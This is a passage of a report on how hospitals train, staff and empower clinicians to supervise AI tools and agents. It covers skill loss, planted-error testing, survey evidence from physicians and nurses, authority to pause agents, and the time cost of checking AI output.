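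Practice on faulty outputs probably has the best experimental support, although the evidence comes from visual search, where short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. A clinic could copy this with a weekly set of 20 renewals, six of them wrong, and tell the reviewer straight away which errors she missed. Some of the six errors should be omissions, since wrong doses are easier to spot. The clinic should also count the good renewals she rejects, in case the practice makes her too suspicious. General instruction looks weaker, given how the Pakistani physicians fared after it.

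Professional societies have begun to define competencies. Bennett and colleagues want heart-ultrasound staff to learn data literacy, quality assurance and how to interpret AI models. Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) write in *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* that the European Society for Organ Transplantation also considers AI literacy essential. European endoscopists have a curriculum for using AI, though Levartovsky and Kopylov complained while it was being prepared that such guidance rests on little evidence.

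In *Domain Knowledge Plus AI Fluency*, Frehywot and Vovides (2026) argue that health workers need both knowledge of their field and fluency in AI. They cite a European survey in which only 13.8% of professionals felt their training had prepared them for AI. They also report that staff used AI tools more after awareness workshops, but this doesn't show whether staff got better at catching errors. The paper covers AI from electricity supply to chips to applications, and a nurse who has to check drafts doesn't need most of this.

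A certificate for supervisors would be more useful if it tested performance. The candidate could decide some cases unaided, review AI outputs with known faults, and then stop a test agent and report what went wrong. The test needs a large set of faults, because someone who catches 16 of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%, and passing at a mark of 80% would often depend on luck. If they catch 80 of 100, the range is about 71% to 87%. The certificate should also expire, since the AI will change.

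Hospitals are adopting safeguards without waiting for trials. On 29 October, Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reported that they were putting safeguards in place to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment. Dyrda (2026), in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*, reports that Banner Health scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees. To learn whether a safeguard works, a hospital would have to test its doctors without AI before introducing the safeguard and again a year later, preferably comparing them with doctors in a department that hadn't yet adopted it.

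### Skills that medicine can afford to lose

Preserving every skill would be a mistake, because practicing takes time away from patients. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, once worried that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Surgeons can now handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen, Chehade said fifteen or twenty years later in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026). This is one surgeon's recollection, without complication rates, and it doesn't cover what happened to patients before the technology improved.

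Van de Sande and colleagues prefer the term "skill reallocation". If software reliably spots polyps, an endoscopist can give more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They think this becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading. The principle is sound, but the Polish figures don't show such a benefit, since detection with the software on was no better than before the software arrived.

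A skill can safely lapse if four conditions hold:

1. The tool does the task at least as well as people did, judged by what happens to patients.
2. Staff can tell when it has failed without using the skill they have lost.
3. If it stops working, a substitute is available before anyone comes to harm.
4. Enough people keep the skill to test the tool, correct it and teach others.

Satellite navigation mostly meets the conditions, because a driver who makes a mistake sends herself the wrong way and soon notices. Finding polyps fails the second condition, because a missed growth looks exactly like a healthy bowel. The third condition matters more for hospitals than it might seem, because cyber-attacks could suddenly remove AI support, as Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, points out. A patient in the emergency department can't wait a day for the system to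 come back, though a renewal usually can.

Diagnosis is the hardest case. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports that two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. They want clinicians to keep the work of weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and answering for the outcome. That division is reasonable, but doctors still need to learn to diagnose, because a doctor who can't tell a plausible diagnosis from a dangerous one can't weigh the risk of acting on it. Doctors may no longer need to outperform AI on rare diseases, though, so medical schools could use some of the time they now spend on those diseases to teach students to recognise emergencies and examine patients.

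In the renewal clinic, physicians could probably stop memorising long lists of drug interactions, which software has checked for years and which they can look up. They would still need to remember the link between metformin and the kidneys for as long as the agent can miss it without warning. Once a fixed rule fetches the kidney test and blocks the order if the result is missing, the reviewing physician would no longer need to remember the exact threshold, but whoever maintains the rule would.

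## How organisations staff supervision and what workers report

A physician who has kept her prescribing skills can still fail as a supervisor if her clinic gives her 20 seconds for each renewal, or if nobody has told her how to stop the AI agent. The evidence on whether staff get the time and authority they need comes mainly from surveys and interviews. Most of these come from organisations with a stake in the results, and few include direct questions about checking the AI's work.

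### What physicians expect

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) collected answers from 1,692 American physicians between 15 January and 2 February. Asked how AI could affect their wellbeing, 73% expected less administrative work and 70% expected to hand over some clinical tasks. The published results don't include the time physicians spend checking AI output. A physician who saves ten minutes of typing but spends eight correcting the draft could answer the same way as one who has nothing to correct.

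According to the survey's summary, more than 80% of physicians use AI professionally. That total includes 9% who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered, and only 72% named a use of their own. This uncertainty is a problem for supervision because physicians can't check a system they don't know is there.

Physicians also ranked clear rules on liability for errors first among seven regulatory measures that might increase their trust in AI, ahead of monitoring products after release. Seven in ten worried that students and residents would lose skills because of AI, while 28% were as worried about losing their own.

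Aránguiz Dias and colleagues asked more directly about supervision in their Stanford-led interviews in late 2025. One participant, a doctoral student in biomedical data science, said that "verification is probably a bigger bottleneck than generation" and described clinicians as increasingly "chaperoning" AI systems. The paper lists only two of its 20 interviewees as clinical end users, a medical student and a nurse practitioner, so it is better evidence of how people who build and study these systems see the work than of how it feels on a ward.

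### What nurses report

In a 2026 survey of 2,240 American nurses by the hiring platform Incredible Health, 44% used AI, up from 15% a year earlier, according to EMARKETER's *Nurses' AI use surges, but training and time-savings lag as skepticism remains*. About two-thirds of the users turned to general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which a hospital may have no way to log. Pearson (2026), in *As AI becomes integral to nursing*, gives the same usage figures and adds that only 8% of nurses said their employer had clearly explained how it wanted them to use AI. One in five had seen AI tools appear in their work without notice or explanation.

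The most detailed recent account, *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), is critical. Wells and Park held focus groups with nurses, reviewed industry and news sources, and refined the results with feedback from a workshop. They looked closely at three tools: Timpani, which schedules staff; Oxevision, which monitors patients; and Epic's AI charting. Their publisher, the AI Now Institute, works with healthcare unions and wants its research to support action against what it sees as the industry's excesses.

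The study, published on 16 November, opens with a composite nurse called Susan. She had asked not to work tonight's shift, but all week she couldn't find anyone able to override the AI scheduling system. During the shift she checks AI-generated chart summaries and orders for errors and suggests corrections. She never wanted an office job, but she now spends much of her time at a screen "fixing outputs".

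Susan's day is a composite that Wells and Park built from real nurses' experiences, so it can't show how many nurses have days like hers or how long the corrections take. They also write that employers often give nurses untested tools with "no guidance about who is responsible" for errors, citing a magazine article and a 2024 survey by National Nurses United (NNU), a union that opposes much of the AI now entering hospitals.

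In a union's survey of nurses, reported by the Advisory Board (2024), 40% of those whose workplaces used software to predict patients' outcomes, complications and discharge needs said they couldn't change the scores to reflect their own judgment. Hospitals may have changed their systems since, and the union's respondents may be more dissatisfied than other nurses. Clinicians elsewhere can overrule software. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a 2026 review, found four studies in which they overrode between 12% and 38% of alerts.

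Hospitals' own accounts are more positive. In Fierce Healthcare's *AI won’t fix nurse burnout. Nurses will*, Advocate Health says more than 80% of nurses using its documentation tool report meaningful time savings, and that they do less charting after hours. Nurses review and edit every draft the tool writes about the care they gave.

These reports can all be true, because the tools differ in how easily staff can ignore them. A physician can delete a poor draft and write her own reply, but a nurse has to work the shift she is assigned and look into an alarm before she knows it is false. In Indianapolis Business Journal's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis, said false alarms break her concentration and make it hard to tell which alerts are accurate.

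AI may also save time for one worker while another does the checking. *AI Charting Tools Show Racial Bias and Make Errors* reports a warning from nursing researchers at Columbia University that nurses remain legally responsible for verifying and co-signing AI-generated notes. If an AI scribe saves a physician five minutes but adds three minutes to a nurse's work, surveys will find relief among physicians and extra work among nurses, so a hospital has to time both groups to measure the net effect.

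### Twelve deployments with no reported mechanism

A hospital may not collect what its clinicians find, even if they check every output. A review of 12 clinical AI deployments found that nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to continue oversight after launch. Yesil (2026) summarises the review in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* but doesn't give its title or authors, so readers can't easily check how the reviewers chose the studies or what they counted as a formal mechanism.

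Yesil concludes that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent". The finding does not support so strong a conclusion, because a hospital can have a safety committee that its researchers never mention. Studies in this field often omit such details. In the review of decision-support systems, 32 of 50 studies reported only technical performance, with no data on workflow or adoption. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite an analysis in which only 5% of agentic AI evaluations looked at behaviour over a long period.

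Some hospitals do have standing oversight groups. *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer*, an interview study from Northern Ireland, mentions a Radiology AI Council at one large clinical centre and a similar group in the Netherlands. Twelve studies are also too few to rule out such arrangements. Even if they were a random sample of all deployments, which they are not, finding no formal mechanism in any of them would still be compatible with about a quarter of deployments having one.

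The review shows that none of these 12 papers describes a working arrangement that a hospital could copy. It also gives regulators a reason to ask for proof when a hospital claims continuing oversight. The hospital should be able to name the people responsible and at least one change they made after the AI system launched.

### Which outputs need a person first

A hospital can't give every AI output the same attention, so it has to rank them. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, reviewed 21 articles and found proposals to automate routine tasks, require approval for critical ones and make AI actions reversible. The review doesn't test these proposals. Medicare's WISeR pilot already applies a simple version of this approach, in which software may approve a request but only a clinician may deny one.

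The ranking depends on the setting as well as the task. One of Aránguiz Dias's interviewees, a professor of medicine, argued that a moderate error rate might be tolerable in outpatient care, where clinicians can correct errors at a follow-up visit, but not in an emergency room.

Reversibility helps only if somebody notices the error in time. Staff can cancel a metformin prescription for weeks before it does harm, but nobody will cancel it if the missing kidney test stays hidden. A clinic and an insurer might therefore rank some common outputs like this, from the lightest check to the heaviest:

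| Output | Likely harm from an unnoticed error | Chance of undoing it | Suggested check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine appointment | A wasted or late visit | Good, since the patient sees the date | Sample bookings and follow up complaints |
| Insurer's approval | An unneeded treatment | Partial | Sample afterwards |
| Billing code | A false bill | Good until the clinic submits it | Sample before billing |
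| Reply to a patient | Delay in an emergency | Poor once the patient relies on it | A clinician approves each one |
| Metformin renewal | A dangerous build-up of acid | Good for weeks, if anyone notices | A fixed rule for the kidney test, then approval |
| Insurer's denial | No treatment | Slow, and few patients appeal | A clinician decides each one from the record |

No trial has tested this ranking, and individual cases can move higher. An appointment for a suspected cancer, for example, needs more protection than a routine check-up. The clinic should also revise the ranking when its own audits find unexpected errors.

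### Who can approve, override and stop

A reviewer may have the authority to reject one prescription but not to switch off the agent that keeps writing similar ones. The hospital needs to assign both powers and say who can change a score or a schedule, which Susan couldn't find out.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose a way to divide the work. Their framework came out of a 2025 research seminar and has three layers:

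- someone who checks and corrects single outputs as they appear, such as a radiologist who fixes an AI-written report
- someone who watches performance over many cases and can have the system retrained or redesigned
- someone who enforces legal and contractual duties, such as a compliance officer who uses patients' reports to demand changes.

The framework requires the organisation to explicitly appoint and train these people. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organisation that doesn't do this can create an "illusion of human control", in which people have responsibility without the means to prevent harm. They illustrate the framework with examples but don't test whether hospitals that use it have fewer errors.

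Tsipursky (2026), in *Why Hospitals Need Authority Maps for AI Agents*, suggests a more practical document, a map that would list each agent's accountable owner, the data it may read, the actions it may take alone and the actions that need a person's approval. Tsipursky, who runs a consultancy, gives no example of a hospital that has used one. But the need is plausible, because a hospital can't give anyone the authority to stop an agent it doesn't know it has. The article cites a September survey of 250 American healthcare leaders in which 28% had agents in production and 72% reported AI tools or agents that staff had deployed without formal IT approval.

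The best working example of authority to stop an AI system comes from the Boston trial of Google's AMIE. The supervising physicians worked from written grounds for ending a conversation, so they didn't have to decide in the moment whether a situation was serious enough to interfere. They never had to end a conversation on those grounds, so the trial doesn't show whether they would have acted in time.

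A ward could let any nurse who sees an agent make a dangerous error pause it for her unit, at any hour, without asking permission. Only a named clinical safety officer who has reviewed the case could restart it. A mistaken pause would mean some hours of manual work, so the ward also needs enough staff to do that work. If it has cut those staff because of the agent, nurses will hesitate to pause it.

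Written responsibilities should extend beyond the hospital. An AMA issue brief assigns separate duties to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations, as Vaidya reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (2026). Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, proposes assigning duties over a system's whole life, from design to incident investigation and redress. Agyei's reason is that organisations often leave it unclear who must monitor and correct a system after buying it. The brief and Agyei's proposal are recommendations, which bind a hospital only if it writes them into its contracts and job descriptions.

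### Workload, protected time and planted errors

Laboratories that screen Pap tests have a legal limit on slides per day, but a limit on how much AI output each person supervises has only been proposed. A clinic that wants such a limit could base each reviewer's on their measured accuracy, as those laboratories must.

Protected time for review is also still at the proposal stage. Gaube and colleagues include the time available for review in their template for documenting oversight. The EU AI Act's duty on hospitals to support staff who oversee AI doesn't apply yet. Advocate requires nurses to review every draft, which is a stronger commitment than many hospitals make, but that rule doesn't by itself schedule time for the reviews.

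To protect time for checking, a manager has to count it as work. If a unit produces 150 AI-drafted notes a day and each needs two minutes, the rota should show five hours of review, with someone else covering the reviewer's patients and calls. Without that cover, supervision can interrupt care, as when an alert from a remote "virtual nurse" interrupts Susan's visit to one patient and sends her to another.

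Planted errors can show whether the limit and the protected time are working. The law requires laboratories to run control samples with known values, and the trials in Pakistan tested physicians with deliberately wrong advice. In routine care, planting errors to test staff who review AI output is still a proposal, which Mitchell and colleagues made for agents in general.

Besides measuring a catch rate, a clinic could use planted errors to compare how well reviewers perform at the start and end of a session. Suppose it plants eight errors a day for five working weeks, 100 in reviewers' first hour and 100 in their fourth. If the reviewers catch 75 of the early errors and 55 of the late ones, the difference is 20 percentage points, give or take 13. Data from its own staff and software would then give the clinic good grounds to end sessions after three hours.

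Staff may see these tests as more surveillance. In a survey reported in September, 65% of hospital nursing staff described behavioural tracking at work (Diaz, 2026, *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched*). Reviewers who fear punishment may reject every doubtful output, which would delay care and make the test results useless for setting workloads.

The clinic should therefore agree the rules before it plants any errors. Reviewers would know that some errors are planted and would see their own results, while managers would normally see only the team average. There would have to be exceptions, because a hospital can't ignore a reviewer who misses four out of five errors. It could first reduce the reviewer's workload and provide more practice, then reassign them if their results don't improve.

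### Getting findings to someone who can act

A reviewer who corrects the same AI mistake every day is making up for a fault that the developer should fix in the software. The AMA's respondents seem to recognise this, since a designated channel for reporting problems was among their top requirements for adopting AI. The Radiology AI Council and the Dutch group show that hospitals can create a permanent place to send such reports.

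It is less clear what should make those groups act. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a May 2026 review of earlier reviews, concludes that researchers have argued enough for monitoring and now need to show how to do it. It lists several open questions, including which measurements should trigger action. Hospitals also often learn the true outcome late, or for only a few patients.

Utah's newer care-pathway pilots have a written rule that restores full physician review after a serious failure, without first needing a committee's agreement. A clinic could set similar rules for less serious findings. For example, one metformin renewal without a kidney test could pause all metformin renewals that day, while a rise in minor wording errors could wait for the monthly meeting.

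Each finding also needs an owner and a deadline. If a nurse reports that summaries leave out allergies, the owner should tell her by an agreed date what the developer changed, or why the hospital decided to change nothing. Staff who never hear back will probably stop reporting, and the drop in reports could look like an improvement.

*AI Charting Tools Show Racial Bias and Make Errors* reports significantly higher error rates in AI scribes' notes about Black patients. An audit that only counts errors per 100 notes would miss that difference, so whoever receives the findings should compare error rates between groups of patients and have the power to withdraw the tool if the gap is large.

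### Nurses' councils, unions and worker panels

Staff who do a task know details that its designers miss. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, gives the example of a hospital redesigning emergency triage (Hagland, 2026, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*). The hospital needs a nurse who understands the record system, but also one who works in triage and knows what happens when an alert arrives during an assessment. Goettl worries that developers hire physicians as their clinical experts and forget nurses, then hand over tools that add to nurses' work.

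Several health systems say they involve staff:

- UCLA Health has an AI Focus Group that develops and evaluates nursing tools with the system's data office and vendors. One tool summarises recent events in a patient's chart, using limits that the nurse sets.
- At UCSF Health, "we don't make top-down decisions when it comes to nursing practices", a representative named Burke told the University of California.
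- Advocate Health credits its time savings partly to the nurses who helped design its documentation tool.
- Workers at Kaiser, HCA and Mayo Clinic shape AI investments and the design of tools, as Diaz reports in *The new voice in health system AI decisions* (2026).

Most of these accounts come from the health systems themselves, and none shows that staff involvement led reviewers to catch more errors. Staff who are involved in one decision may not have influence over the next. HCA is on the list, but Wells and Park criticise its scheduling software, Timpani, among other tools.

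A panel can also fail because it has no power. If managers can overrule it without giving reasons, its members will appear to have endorsed decisions they didn't make. Physicians seem to want more say than that. In the AMA survey, 55% wanted their practice to consult them about adopting AI, and another 30% wanted to be responsible for it. A reasonable minimum is that staff see the test results before launch, can delay a launch over a specific safety concern, and review the tool again after some months of use.

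Unions can make such promises enforceable, though they disagree about what to ask for. Tech Policy Press describes NNU as far more opposed to AI than most American unions, many of which accept the technology and ask to take part in deploying it. NNU's president, Cathy Kennedy, traces the union's position to earlier algorithms that hospitals presented as solutions to nursing shortages.

A dispute in New York is an early test of AI protections in union contracts. Jacobin's *Bronx Hospital Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Their Jobs* (2026) reports that about a dozen nurses at Montefiore Hospital in the Bronx learned that a contract with Datavant, a company known for its heavy use of AI, would replace their jobs. The New York State Nurses Association says this breaks AI protections that nurses won in a strike. A hospital could reply that it has outsourced the work to a company rather than given it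 to software, so such clauses need to cover contractors who use AI as well as AI the hospital runs itself.

### Does checking cost more than it saves?

Full checking can consume the time that AI saves, while light checking lets errors through. The objection is correct for some tasks and wrong for others, and a simple sum can tell them apart. Let T be the minutes a task takes without AI, c the minutes needed to check the AI's version, p the share of outputs that staff must redo, and r the minutes each one takes to redo. The saving per output is then:

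T − c − p × r

If a discharge summary takes 15 minutes to write, four to check and ten to redo, and one in five needs redoing, checking every AI draft saves an average of nine minutes per summary (15 minus four for checking and an average of two for redoing). If a renewal takes two minutes by hand, one and a half to check and two to redo, the average saving is only six seconds when one in five needs redoing, and nothing when one in four does. Checking every draft therefore saves the most time on work that is slow to produce and quick to check.

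One of Aránguiz Dias's interviewees described an AI assistant that helps clinicians program deep brain stimulators, implants that treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. It cuts the clinician's time from 15 minutes to five per patient, and "the clinician still reviews it" before any change takes effect. In a clinic with 12 such patients a day, that would free two hours. But this is one professor's account, and it does not include a count of the errors that remained.

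Checking time also needs to be subtracted from published savings. McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* reports that Mercy Health cut the time nurses spent documenting end-of-shift notes by 83%. If a note used to take 12 minutes, it would now take about two. Any checking outside those two minutes, including by the nurse who starts the next shift, would reduce the roughly ten-minute saving.

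Among the studies that measured time, the UCLA trial found a modest net saving with one scribe, while the UC San Diego study of message drafts found something closer to a loss. Neither counted the errors reviewers missed, so a saving could partly reflect careless checking. Only the Swedish mammography trial measured both the work saved and the cancers missed.

That trial saved time by removing a second reader, which a clinic with only one reviewer can't do. Such a clinic can still reduce the reviewer's workload by using AI for fewer tasks, or by having ordinary software check whatever fixed rules can verify, such as whether a recent kidney test exists, so that the reviewer handles only the questions that need judgment.

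Some managers will check AI results lightly and rely on clinicians to notice anything serious. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a patient-safety organisation, has called relying on clinicians alone to double-check AI results "an unreliable safety strategy", according to *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*. If a critical process saves time only when reviewers skim, the hospital should work out the full cost of proper review before buying the system, and keep the task with staff if that cost is too high.
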